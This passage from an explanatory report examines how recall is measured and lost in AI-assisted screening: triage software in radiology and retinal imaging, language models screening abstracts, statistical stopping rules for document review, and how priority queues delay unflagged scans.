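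An average can hide a large gap of this kind. If 900 of 1,000 relevant items come from one group and 100 from another, recall of 84% in the larger group and 44% in the smaller gives an overall recall of 80%.

Recall can also change when a tool, or a similar one, is used on another population. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. Recall ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. In the study with the lowest recall, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million images from India and missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. Only one cleared image in a thousand was abnormal, so a casual check would have looked reassuring. The review attributes the variation to whether the images came from hospital patients (96.2% recall) or the general population (99.9%). But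 the Indian study is in the general-population group, so 99.9% is a poor guide to what a new screening programme should expect.

### When a lower cut-off helps, and when it doesn't

In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody reads the images that software classifies as negative. They used 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul and commercial software from VUNO, which employed at least one of the researchers. Three specialists had already read every photograph. To simulate this workflow, the researchers kept the specialists' readings for images the software had flagged and counted all the others as negative. They judged each specialist against the other two, and left out images on which those two disagreed.

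The software screened for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels), retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) and age-related macular degeneration (damage to the central retina).

| Disease | Recall, specialists reading everything | Recall with the software | Share of images read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.7% | 88.4% | 7–8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12% |
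| Macular degeneration | 85.7% | 84.5% | 14–17% |

The losses are statistically significant but small, at about 15 images per specialist for diabetic retinopathy and eight for macular degeneration. One specialist, reading without the software, recognised only 65% of the macular degeneration that the other two agreed on, so differences between readers were larger than the software's effect.

The developers had chosen cut-offs that gave 99% recall on a separate set of images. On the Seoul images, the software rejected 3.3% of those with diabetic retinopathy, not counting any that the specialists had also missed, so its recall was below 97%.

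The researchers then tried a more cautious cut-off, which aimed for 99.5%. For diabetic retinopathy, the loss shrank from about three percentage points to one, and specialists had to read only 8% to 9% of the images. For macular degeneration, the share they had to read rose to between 18% and 22%, with little gain in recall.

Many of the missed retinopathy images probably had scores just below the original cut-off, while the missed macular degeneration images probably had much lower ones. Park and colleagues looked at 12 diseased images that the software had rejected for all three diseases. Specialists had labelled seven of them as macular degeneration, but three of these seven showed patches of damage associated with severe short-sightedness. The specialists' form had no category for that condition or for "other abnormality", so they may have chosen the nearest label. Software that has learned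 the typical signs of macular degeneration would give such an eye a low score, and lowering the cut-off slightly would mostly add eyes with ordinary signs of ageing.

The researchers attribute most of the apparent loss to this mismatch, although they caution that looking at 12 images can't establish the causes. In their view, the software was partly right, because some of these eyes did not have the disease it screens for. But the patients still had damaged retinas that no specialist would have seen.

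A lower cut-off therefore recovers items that the model narrowly rejected. Unless people read nearly everything, it does little for items that lack the features the model scores highly. Those items need new training examples, a different target, or another way to reach a reviewer. The retinal study offers a modest example: when specialists read every image that the software had flagged for *any* of the three diseases, recall for detecting at least one disease fell by only 0.8 percentage points, though they had to read 28% to 30% of the images.

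### Language models as screeners

Language models that work from written criteria alone avoid the problem of unrepresentative examples, but their recall varies widely between tasks. Huotala and colleagues tested nine models on 34,528 abstracts. Averaged over the models, recall ranged from 28% on one review to 86% on another. The seven larger models had similar overall accuracy, and accuracy varied more between reviews than between those models. One small model reached 100% recall by accepting nearly everything.

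The models in that test are now old, but other results vary too. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, a 2026 test of three models on five reviews, reports recall of 77% to 100% at the abstract stage. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports an average recall of 84%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, for 515 prompts tried on four reviews. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* found that small models could reach perfect recall on the reviews it covered, but with many false alarms.

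How people submit the records may matter as well. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 83% of the known eligible records when it received them in files of about 100, and 67% when it received all 1,131 at once. The two human workflows found 82% and 83%. (The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of file size.)

In several studies of records that the models wrongly rejected, a common cause was applying the criteria too literally. People usually keep an abstract when in doubt, because the full text may settle the matter. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, wrong exclusions became more likely as the criteria became more complex. Looser instructions raised recall to 98%, but the researchers wrote them after examining the missed studies, so the instructions might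 work less well on a new review.

*LitAutoScreener* describes a DeepSeek model that rejected relevant vaccine trials. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor understanding of trial design, and note that a short abstract may omit safety results reported in the full paper. GPT-4 Turbo probably made a similar mistake in *Is Large Language Model-Assisted Citation Screening Feasible in a Scoping Review*, where OpenAI's later o1 model matched human performance. Better models may therefore avoid some of these errors.

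In the legal comparison, the generative tool had 88% recall, missing about nine of the expert's 73 relevant documents. The tool sorts documents into a few categories instead of giving each a fine-grained score, and Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs. The more inclusive one gave the 88%. The data don't show whether the missed documents had anything in common.

Some teams already let models exclude records without a person checking each decision. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, a 2026 review, used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen 436 records, and the model rejected 339. The authors later rechecked 100 of the rejected records and found two that the model should have kept, which suggests that it wrongly rejected about seven in all.

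### Misses that share a cause

Suppose the 1,000 relevant items in the running example concern 20 separate incidents, with 50 items on each, and the tool misses 200 items, for a recall of 80%. If the misses are scattered at random, reviewers lose about ten items per incident and still learn about all 20 incidents. But with the same recall, misses that share a cause, such as an unfamiliar code word, could account for all 50 items on each of four incidents, and reviewers would never know that those incidents happened.

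Shared causes also distort averages. If 80 of 100 equally sized drug trials found side effects in 10% of patients and the other 20 found them in 30%, the true average is 14%. Losing 20 trials at random leaves the expected average at 14%, though with more uncertainty. Losing the 20 trials with the worst results lowers the average to 10%, and reviewers could not detect the error from the remaining trials.

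A second check is much less useful when it shares the weaknesses of the first. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of the relevant items will both miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. The scoping review reports how many of the 316 known eligible records both workflows in each pair missed. For comparison, the last column below shows how many both would miss if their errors were unrelated.

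| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a repeat run of GPT-5.4 | 55 and 54 | 40 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 72 and 55 | 21 | 13 |
| Team of assistants and GPT-5.4 | 56 and 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 54 and 55 | 9 | 9 |
| Lead reviewer and team of assistants | 54 and 56 | 6 | 10 |

Running GPT-5.4 again recovered only 15 of the 55 records it had missed the first time. Adding the lead reviewer's decisions recovered 46, but also meant fetching 648 full texts instead of 548.

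The contrast is probably real, but the exact counts are uncertain, because the 316 include only the eligible records the researchers know about. The lead reviewer also made the final decisions on eligibility, which may have favoured the records she had picked herself.

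## Cut-offs and stopping rules

Recall depends on both the quality of the ranking and where reviewers stop reading. Some organisations set a cut-off in advance. Others have reviewers work down the ranking until they meet the conditions of a stopping rule.

### Fixed cut-offs

A cut-off can be a score, a share of the collection, or the number of items that staff have time to read. None of these is a recall target, and the resulting recall may surprise the people who chose the cut-off.

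Suppose software excludes every record it rates as less than 1% likely to be relevant. If it removes 90,000 records whose scores average 0.2%, and the scores are accurate, 180 of those records are relevant. In a collection with 1,000 relevant records, the software would have excluded 18% of them. The scores may also be inaccurate, since many ranking models produce scores that rank items but can't be treated as probabilities until someone has checked them against real outcomes. And a cut-off chosen on one collection can perform differently on the next, as the retinal software's did in Seoul.

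A limit based on staff time fixes the workload but lets recall vary. For example, a team might have time to read 10,000 alerts a month. One month there are 100,000 alerts, 1,000 of them relevant, and the team reads the top 10% and finds 800 relevant ones. The next month there are 200,000 alerts, 2,000 of them relevant. The team can now read only the top 5%, which might contain 1,200 relevant ones. Recall has dropped from 80% to 60%, although the software and the reviewers are the same. Precision has risen from 8% to 12%, so a manager who watches only precision would think the process had improved.

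### Simple stopping rules

Reviewers working down a ranked list know how many relevant items they have found, but not how many exist. Researchers who test ranking software on completed reviews know both, and they often report how much reading a team would save by stopping as soon as recall reaches 95%. A team running a new review can't count on that saving because it can't tell when it has reached that level, as Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*. Most ready-to-use screening tools have no built-in stopping rule, according to Spiero and colleagues, so teams often adopt simple rules of their own.

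Under one such rule, reviewers read a random sample before they start on the ranking, use it to estimate the total number of relevant records, and stop once they have found, say, 95% of that number. Lawyers call this the countdown method. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how it would perform with a sample of 1,000 from 20,000 records, 500 of which are relevant.

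On average the sample will contain 25 relevant records, but it could easily contain 22 or 30. With 22, the estimated total is 440, so reviewers stop after finding 418, a recall of 84%. With 30, the estimate is 600, and reviewers read the whole collection looking for 570 relevant records when only 500 exist. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found that recall falls short of 95% in 48% of cases and that reviewers save no work in another 29%, so the rule works as intended in only 23%. Both kinds of error remain frequent even with very large samples.

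The rule does even worse when relevant records are scarce. If ten of 4,878 records are relevant, a 1% sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated total is then zero. If the sample contains one, the estimate is about 100.

Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, tested this rule and two others in 35,000 simulations with the ranking tool ASReview. They used five completed reviews, including the collection of 4,878 records just described. Each simulation trained the model on a random sample of 1% to 30% of the records, and the tool then ranked the rest. The estimate from the starting sample gave the right stopping point in only 2% of the simulations. It was too high in about 40% and too low in 58%. In the worst case, reviewers would have missed 84 of 104 relevant records.

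#### A run of irrelevant items

Another popular rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant items in a row, such as 50. A long enough run suggests that few relevant items are left, but a run of 50 is weak evidence of this. If 2% of the unread items were relevant and reviewers read them in random order, there would be a 36% chance that the next 50 were all irrelevant (0.98⁵⁰).

The rule also doesn't account for how many records are left. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a team that stops with 3,000 unread misses 60 relevant records, while a team that stops with 9,000 unread misses 180. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen note that the same low share of relevant records among the unread can mean lower recall after a good ranking than after a poor one, because the good one leaves more records unread.

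In any review, stopping after a certain number of irrelevant items in a row would bring the team close to its target, but the team can't know that number in advance. *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* notes that the same rule may stop a review too early when the ranking is poor and too late when it is good. Relevant items can also come in clusters separated by a long run of irrelevant ones, like the invoice and holiday emails in the bribery example.

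Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated the rule on 20 completed reviews and one similar dataset. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of cases. In the worst 5% of runs, recall was 53% or lower. Waiting for 200 in a row was also unreliable.

Kempny and colleagues describe a review of how people enter organised crime groups. The search returned 35,353 records, and the team stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row, having read about 2,900. The team then checked the reference lists of the studies it had included and found further relevant records among those it had excluded.

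#### A fixed share of the collection

Some teams decide in advance to read a fixed share, such as the top 10%. The ASReview simulations show how much the share they need to read varies. In the table below, the longest gap is the longest run of irrelevant records between two relevant ones, as a share of the collection. A team using the run rule would have missed at least one relevant record if it had stopped after a shorter run.

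| Subject of the review | Records | Relevant | Average share read before the last relevant record | Lowest and highest share | Average longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vessel disease and dementia | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 4.4% | 2% |
| Predicting software faults | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% | 1.8% to 22.4% | 10% |
| Older cancer patients' role in treatment decisions | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% | 6.3% to 53.3% | 23% |
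| Treatments for Wilson disease | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% | 4.2% to 60.1% | 31% |
| The haemophilia drug emicizumab | 975 | 74 | 76.9% | 18.9% to 94.5% | 14% |

Reading the top 10% would have been more than enough for the review of small vessel disease and far too little for the one on emicizumab. The true workload is higher than these figures suggest, because they evidently leave out the starting sample. (The highest share for small vessel disease is 4.4%, yet most of those simulations began by reading at least 5% of the records.)

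The study set a very strict standard by counting a rule as failing if it missed a single relevant record. Missing one of the 104 studies on software faults still leaves recall of 99%, which many teams would accept. The last relevant record can also be unusual and rank far below the others, so reaching 95% recall may take much less reading than finding every record. The study tested only simple rules with ASReview's default model, so it doesn't show that every stopping rule fails. But Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used a 95% target and still found the early-sample and run rules unreliable.

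*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. Almost all either could not reliably stop without missing relevant records or saved much less screening work than they could have. Only one reliably met its recall target, and it tended to stop late.

### Testing a random sample of the unread items

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical stopping rule. At some point, reviewers switch from following the ranking to reading unread records at random. They stop screening once the results would be very unlikely if recall were still below the target.

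Suppose reviewers of 10,000 records want recall of at least 95%. They have read the top 3,000 and found 190 relevant ones. Since 190 is 95% of 200, they have reached the target if at most ten of the 7,000 unread records are relevant.

The reviewers now draw *n* of the 7,000 unread records at random and find nothing relevant. How likely is this if 11 relevant records remain? Each of the 11 has a chance of 1 − *n*/7,000 of not being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is approximately

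(1 − *n*/7,000)¹¹

With a sample of 100, this probability is 85%, so finding no relevant records is weak evidence for stopping. It falls to 44% with a sample of 500, 18% with 1,000 and 5% with about 1,670. If reviewers read that many random records and none is relevant, they can stop at 95% confidence, having read 4,670 of the 10,000 records in total.

The 95% confidence level means that if recall were below the target, a sample of this size would contain no relevant records at most 5% of the time. The calculation uses 11 because it is the smallest number of unread relevant records that would put recall below 95%. If there were more, a sample containing none would be even less likely.

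The exact version uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of each possible result when someone draws items from a finite collection without putting them back. It also covers samples that do contain relevant records. The steps are:

1. Calculate *K*, the smallest number of relevant records that could have been unread when sampling began if recall is still below the target. This is (relevant records found so far, including those in the sample ÷ target recall) − relevant records found before sampling + 1, rounded down.
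2. Calculate the chance of finding as few relevant records as the sample contains, or fewer, if *K* were unread when sampling began.
3. Stop if this chance is below 5%. Otherwise, keep sampling.

In the example, *K* = 190 ÷ 0.95 − 190 + 1 = 11. If the reviewers find one relevant record in the sample, the total found rises to 191, *K* rises to 12, and they need a sample of about 2,370 instead of 1,670.

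The test requires a large sample when relevant records are rare. In one of the simulated reviews, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant records, with 5,029 records still unread. Recall was already above 95%, but to show this they had to rule out three or more relevant records remaining. That would take a random sample of about 3,180, or 63% of the unread records, even if the sample contained no relevant ones. In a review with 240 relevant records, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread records, which would take a sample of at least 690.

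In the simulations, the test missed the 95% recall target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records saved 41%, but much of that larger saving came from stopping too early. The test remains valid when the ranking is poor, though reviewers have to read more. With simpler rules, a poor ranking can lower recall.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version that takes less work, which treats the records most recently read from the ranking as if they were a random sample. It saved 17% of the reading and missed the target in only 1% of cases. This version is safe as long as the records the model ranks highest are at least as likely to be relevant as records picked at random. That was true in their simulations, but it could fail if the model ranks a whole group of relevant records at the bottom.

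The test will be too optimistic if reviewers overlook relevant records in the sample, and it doesn't cover records lost before ranking.

### Why checking repeatedly causes bias

The calculation for the empty sample of 1,670 assumes that reviewers check the result only once. In practice, they often recalculate after each record or batch and stop the first time the result looks good enough, which makes a favourable result by chance more likely. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen didn't formally correct for this, although in a separate experiment with a million random samples, their test stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended.

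Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that the same problem affects a widely used method. Before the review, a team draws a random sample and finds, say, ten relevant documents in it. The main reviewers don't know which documents these are. As they work through the ranking, the team estimates recall as the share of the ten that the reviewers have reached, and stops the review as soon as the estimate hits the target.

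Lewis and colleagues use a deliberately simple example in which every document in the collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. With ten sample documents, the team stops on reaching the fifth. Ten random positions divide the ranking into 11 stretches that have the same length on average, so the fifth position is on average only 5/11 of the way down. Average recall is therefore about 45%, even though the estimate at that moment is exactly 50%. In general, for a sample of *n* documents from a collection of *N*,

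average recall = ½ × *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1)/*N*

which is below 50% unless the sample includes the whole collection.

The bias arises because the estimate rises only when the reviewers reach a sample document, and then by ten percentage points at once. A review that stops when the estimate first reaches the target therefore always stops just after one of these jumps.

With a sample of 100, average recall in the example would be 49.5%, so the bias in the average shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The chance of a bad result in any one review is a bigger concern. If the target is 80% and the team stops when it reaches the eighth of ten sample documents, recall averages 73% and falls short of 80% about two-thirds of the time.

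Repeated checks of the excluded set have a similar flaw. A team may review until few relevant documents are turning up, then sample the unread documents and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. If it does contain something, the team adds the sample to the training data, resumes the review and later tests again. Suppose recall is too low, but each test has a 20% chance of missing this. Over three tests, the chance that the team stops too early is 49%. (A sample that serves only to estimate recall after the review has ended doesn't have this problem.)

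### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues correct the bias by setting in advance how many of the relevant documents in a random sample reviewers must find before they can stop. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the sample needs at least 14 relevant documents. If it has exactly 14, reviewers must find all of them before stopping.

If all the relevant documents are put in the order in which reviewers would find them, the team stops too early only if all 14 sample documents are in the first 80%. Each has an 80% chance of being there, so the chance for all 14 is 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%. With 13 documents it would be 5.5%, just over the limit. The rule is named after the 0.8 quantile, the point 80% of the way through this order. Because the team sets the required number beforehand, reviewers can check their progress after every document without increasing the risk.

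With more sample documents, reviewers can stop before finding them all. They stop once they have found *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which there is at most a 5% chance that *j* or more of the sample documents are in the first 80% of the line.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number that reviewers must find | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
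| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger sample takes more work to draw, but it often reduces the total amount of reading. With only 14 documents, one that the model ranks very low, or one irrelevant document mislabelled as relevant, can force the team to read nearly everything. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on about 160,000 news articles in nine categories, with 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the worst-case review took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. A sample of 21 was worse than 14 for most categories because reviewers still had to find every document in it, whereas a sample of 22 allowed them to miss one.

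The idea builds on *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016). Their rule is to find ten relevant documents by random sampling, then continue the review until it has reached all ten. They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. Lewis and colleagues showed that nine documents are enough for this, and that ten guarantee about 74% recall at the same reliability.

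All these rules require random reading at the start. If 1% of the collection is relevant, finding ten relevant documents takes a random sample of about 1,000, and finding 14 takes about 1,400. A higher recall target requires more random reading. For 95% recall at 95% confidence, a team needs a random sample containing 59 relevant documents, and the review must then find all of them (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%). In the example with 10,000 records and about 200 relevant ones, drawing 59 would take roughly 2,950 random records, compared with 1,670 for the hypergeometric test when its sample contains no relevant records. But the quantile rule works with any software and any reading order, and once reviewers start on the ranking, they never have to leave it to read at random.

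To avoid this extra reading, Cormack and Grossman also proposed a "knee" rule, which needs no sample. It stops the review when relevant documents turn up at a much lower rate than before. On 555 search topics, it was about as reliable as their sampling rule and took substantially less reading. But it has no mathematical guarantee, and they designed it for one ranking method.

### What published reviews report

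Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 evidence syntheses (mostly systematic reviews) published from 2017 to 2024 by three organisations with relatively high methodological standards. Of the 115 that reported using machine learning for screening, 19 used it only to order the records, and reviewers still read them all. The other 96 excluded some records automatically.

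Of those 96, 57 did not say what rule they had used to exclude records. The researchers could classify the rule in 38 others:

| Type of rule | Syntheses |
|---|---|
| Aimed at a recall target | 20 |
| Fixed score cut-off | 9 |
| Simple rule based on results so far, such as a run of irrelevant records | 4 |
| Stopped when new relevant records had nearly ceased to appear | 4 |
| Stopped because of the time spent | 1 |

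The score cut-offs ranged from below 0.1% to below 70%, and none of the nine syntheses gave evidence for its choice. Only seven of the 96 discussed possible bias or other limitations of automatic exclusion.

The 57 syntheses may still have used good rules. Many of the 115 used a ready-made classifier that removes records unlikely to be randomised trials. Its cut-off may well have been sound, and teams may have assumed that naming the tool was enough. But readers of the 57 can't tell how many relevant studies the software is likely to have excluded. More than half of the teams whose rule the researchers could classify had aimed at a recall target, which is encouraging, although teams that choose a rule carefully are probably also more likely to report it.

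### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

Recall counts all relevant items equally, but a large clinical trial can affect a review's conclusion far more than a small one. Two 2026 papers propose stopping when further reading is unlikely to change the decision, regardless of recall.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a stopping method on reviews of medical tests. One question was whether a test detects more than 75% of people who have a disease. As reviewers find each relevant study, the method combines the results so far into an estimate with a 95% confidence interval. Screening stops when the whole interval is above or below 75%. They applied the method to 135 sets of studies. They also applied it to a second question, whether the test gives a false alarm in fewer than 10% of healthy people.

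| | Detection rate above 75%? | False alarm rate below 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with all the studies | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| Recall | 41.5% | 30.9% |
| Documents left unread | 74% | 85% |

With the new method, reviewers got the same answer as from the full set of studies most of the time, after finding less than half of the relevant ones. One version of the knee rule, a simpler method, left 75% of the documents unread, gave the same answer as the full set 98.1% and 99.3% of the time, and found 91% of the relevant studies. On the detection question, it saved as much reading as the new method, with fewer wrong answers and more than twice the recall. The new method has a clearer advantage when the evidence is too weak to support an answer, because it is more likely to keep reviewers reading.

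The method also reintroduces the problem of repeated checking. It computes a new interval after each study and stops the first time the interval clears the threshold, so the final interval is less reliable than a 95% interval should be. Fletcher and Stevenson call the method a heuristic and warn that it may perform poorly when there are few studies or the data are skewed. They excluded questions with fewer than five usable studies, so their test provides little evidence about those.

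A more basic risk is that the studies at the top of the ranking may agree because they are similar. If the 20 drug trials with the worst results in the earlier example ranked near the bottom, the estimate from the other 80 would look stable but be wrong. Only reading further down the ranking would reveal the error, and the method has already ended the reading by then.

Fletcher and Stevenson's other paper, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), weighs the value of reading the next document against its cost. The value of reading it is at most the probability that it contains useful evidence times the value of knowing the truth for certain.

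Their main example is a search for earlier inventions that would invalidate a patent application. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 20% chance that such an invention exists, and that filing the application in that case would leave the client £50,000 worse off than abandoning it. Knowing whether the invention exists is then worth up to 0.2 × £50,000 = £10,000. If the next document has a 0.1% chance of describing such an invention, reading it is worth at most £10. If each document costs £5 to read, the searcher should continue until that chance drops below 0.05%, then stop, even if the search has probably missed something.

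In a test on 1,000 patents, half of which had invalidating documents in the collection, the simplest version of this rule stopped after an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89% of the time. It was set to demand strong evidence before abandoning an application. The quantile rule stopped after 2,148 documents and led to the right decision every time. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule scored much better once they subtracted the cost of reading, but that result depends heavily on the assumed cost. At the cost they used, reading 1,000 documents cost as much as the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions added together. More reading is easier to justify when a wrong decision costs millions and a document takes a minute to read.

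The results for medical tests were more mixed. With the same demanding setting, the best version of the rule stopped after 465 documents on average and led to the right decision 94% of the time, with 38% recall. Most of the wrong decisions were to adopt a test that wasn't good enough, because the rule stopped before reaching the studies that counted against the test. With a setting that accepted weak evidence, reading the first 100 documents balanced effort and benefit better than any version of the rule. All these results assume a yes-or-no decision, a fixed ranking, and scores that the researchers had converted into accurate probabilities using labelled examples.

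Decision-based stopping suits the patent search because one document can settle the question. It doesn't suit tasks where every relevant item matters. Each missed scan may belong to a different patient, and a lawyer who must hand over relevant emails can't withhold half of them because the other half contains the same information. A systematic review falls in between, since readers may later use it to answer questions the stopping rule wasn't designed for, such as how a treatment affects a particular group of patients. Callaghan and colleagues therefore recommend that teams that stop for cost or practical reasons still report the likely effect on recall.

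## Queues in which items are read late or never opened

Many prioritising tools have no cut-off or stopping rule to mark where reading ends. They only reorder the queue, and every item stays in it until somebody gets to it. Reordering can still cause misses, because moving one item forward makes others wait longer, and some of those may be urgent.

### A queue with two classes

Suppose a hospital receives nine scans an hour on average, at random times, and has one radiologist who can read ten an hour. Reading times follow an exponential distribution with an average of six minutes, so most scans are quick and a few take much longer. The average wait before reading starts is

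arrivals ÷ (capacity × (capacity − arrivals)) = 9 ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes

The wait is long even though the radiologist is free 10% of the time, because scans bunch together by chance and the radiologist has too little spare time to clear each bunch quickly.

Now suppose software flags 20% of the scans as urgent. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then reads any flagged scans before the rest. When a flagged scan arrives, there is a 90% chance that the radiologist is in the middle of another one, which will take six more minutes on average. (With exponential reading times, the expected time remaining is the same however long the radiologist has already spent.) That makes 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 minutes. Flagged scans that arrived earlier add a little more. They take up 18% of the radiologist's time, so the wait becomes

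5.4 ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 6.6 minutes

An unflagged scan must also wait for the unflagged scans ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. Its average wait is

5.4 ÷ ((1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.9)) = 66 minutes

The average wait over all scans is still 54 minutes. Because both groups take equally long to read, prioritizing one only moves waiting time to the other.

An urgent scan that the tool fails to flag waits with the other unflagged scans, so its expected wait rises from 54 minutes to 66. If the tool flags 95% of urgent scans, the average wait for an urgent scan falls to about ten minutes, even though one urgent patient in 20 can expect to wait longer than before.

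Flagging more scans would catch more of the urgent ones, but any that the tool still missed would wait longer. If it flagged 40% of scans, the unflagged ones would wait 84 minutes. In a quiet hospital, prioritizing flagged scans changes waiting times by only a few minutes. With five arrivals an hour, the average wait is six minutes without priority. Giving flagged scans priority reduces their average wait to about three minutes and increases it to about seven for the rest.

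### When arrivals exceed capacity

If arrivals rise to 12 an hour, the radiologist can't keep up. Flagged scans arrive at 2.4 an hour and still wait only about eight minutes. Reading them leaves time for 7.6 of the 9.6 unflagged scans that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by two an hour. A manager who monitors only the flagged scans would see their average wait rise by about a minute.

The order in which the radiologist reads the unflagged scans determines which patients the shortage affects. If the radiologist reads the oldest first, every scan gets read, but the waits grow. A new unflagged scan waits about six hours after one day of overload and almost two days after a week. If software ranks the unflagged scans by score, about a fifth of them rank too low to be read while the overload lasts, even though nobody set a cut-off.

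### Triage software in radiology

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software of this kind as a separate category of medical device, defined in its *Total Product Life Cycle* database as image-processing software intended to help prioritise time-sensitive cases. It authorised the first such device in 2018, for a type of stroke, and had cleared more than 87 by late 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy, notes that one device, according to its summary, neither removes cases from the normal reading queue nor de-prioritises them. Leaving every scan in the queue is a safeguard, since a radiologist should eventually read it. But unless the hospital adds staff, moving some scans forward delays the others.

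In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled how triage software changes waiting times. They assumed that a radiologist interrupts the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. With one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes per scan, scans would wait an average of 40 minutes without the software. With software that has 95% recall, flagged scans wait about two minutes and diseased scans it misses wait about 50, so the average diseased scan is read about 36 minutes sooner. When the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the average saving is about two minutes.

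Delays of this size matter for some conditions. The researchers cite an analysis of stroke treatment in which, for every 15 minutes sooner that patients were treated, 3.9% of them ended up less disabled.

A scan can also be urgent for a reason the tool isn't designed to detect. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a queue of brain scans in which software flagged only large vessel occlusion, a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull) waited longer as a result. At the setting that saved the most time for stroke patients, the extra wait averaged under 15 minutes. It grew to about 50 minutes when the software raised many more false alarms.

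Each stroke patient with a blocked artery gained more time than each patient with a haemorrhage lost, but the simulated queue contained about four of these haemorrhage patients for every patient with a blocked artery. Adding a second tool, for subdural haemorrhage, would help patients with that condition but delay everyone whose condition still had no tool. In one scenario, the delayed patients included people with another kind of bleed that the researchers had ranked as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage.

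#### Choosing what to flag

When hospitals in Greater Manchester prepared to introduce software that can detect 124 different findings on chest X-rays, they had to decide which findings would move an X-ray up the queue. Moving more X-rays up would delay the rest. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the software on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, without showing clinicians the results. They also ran it on X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

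The first three columns below come from their study. The study didn't measure waits, so the last two columns show the waits that the same flagging rates would produce in the example with nine scans an hour.

| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays flagged | Cancers not flagged | Wait if flagged (example) | Wait if not flagged (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 118 of 1,282 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
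| 32 | 21.6% | 53 of 1,282 | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 41 | 37.9% | 35 of 1,282 | 8 minutes | 82 minutes |

The researchers, who included staff of the software's maker, chose the list of 32. The longest list would flag 18 more of the cancers than that one, but the 35 it still missed would each wait about 15 minutes longer in the example. The study excluded cancers whose original radiology report described no abnormality, so the share of all lung cancers that go unflagged is probably higher.

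#### Measured waits

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared waits at a US academic hospital before and after it introduced software that flags suspected blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to report for patients who had a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it went from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, not a significant change. A queueing model had predicted savings of about 30 minutes during working hours and two minutes at other times. Scans arrived faster during working hours, so the queue was longer and moving a flagged scan ahead saved more time.

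These averages combine the clots that the software flagged with those it missed. The manufacturer reported recall of 90.6%. If that held at this hospital, the software missed about 100 of the 1,060 patients with clots in the later period, and the model implies that these patients waited longer than they would have without the software.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the recorded completion time was later than the report time. They also compared two periods rather than assigning patients at random, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the saving.

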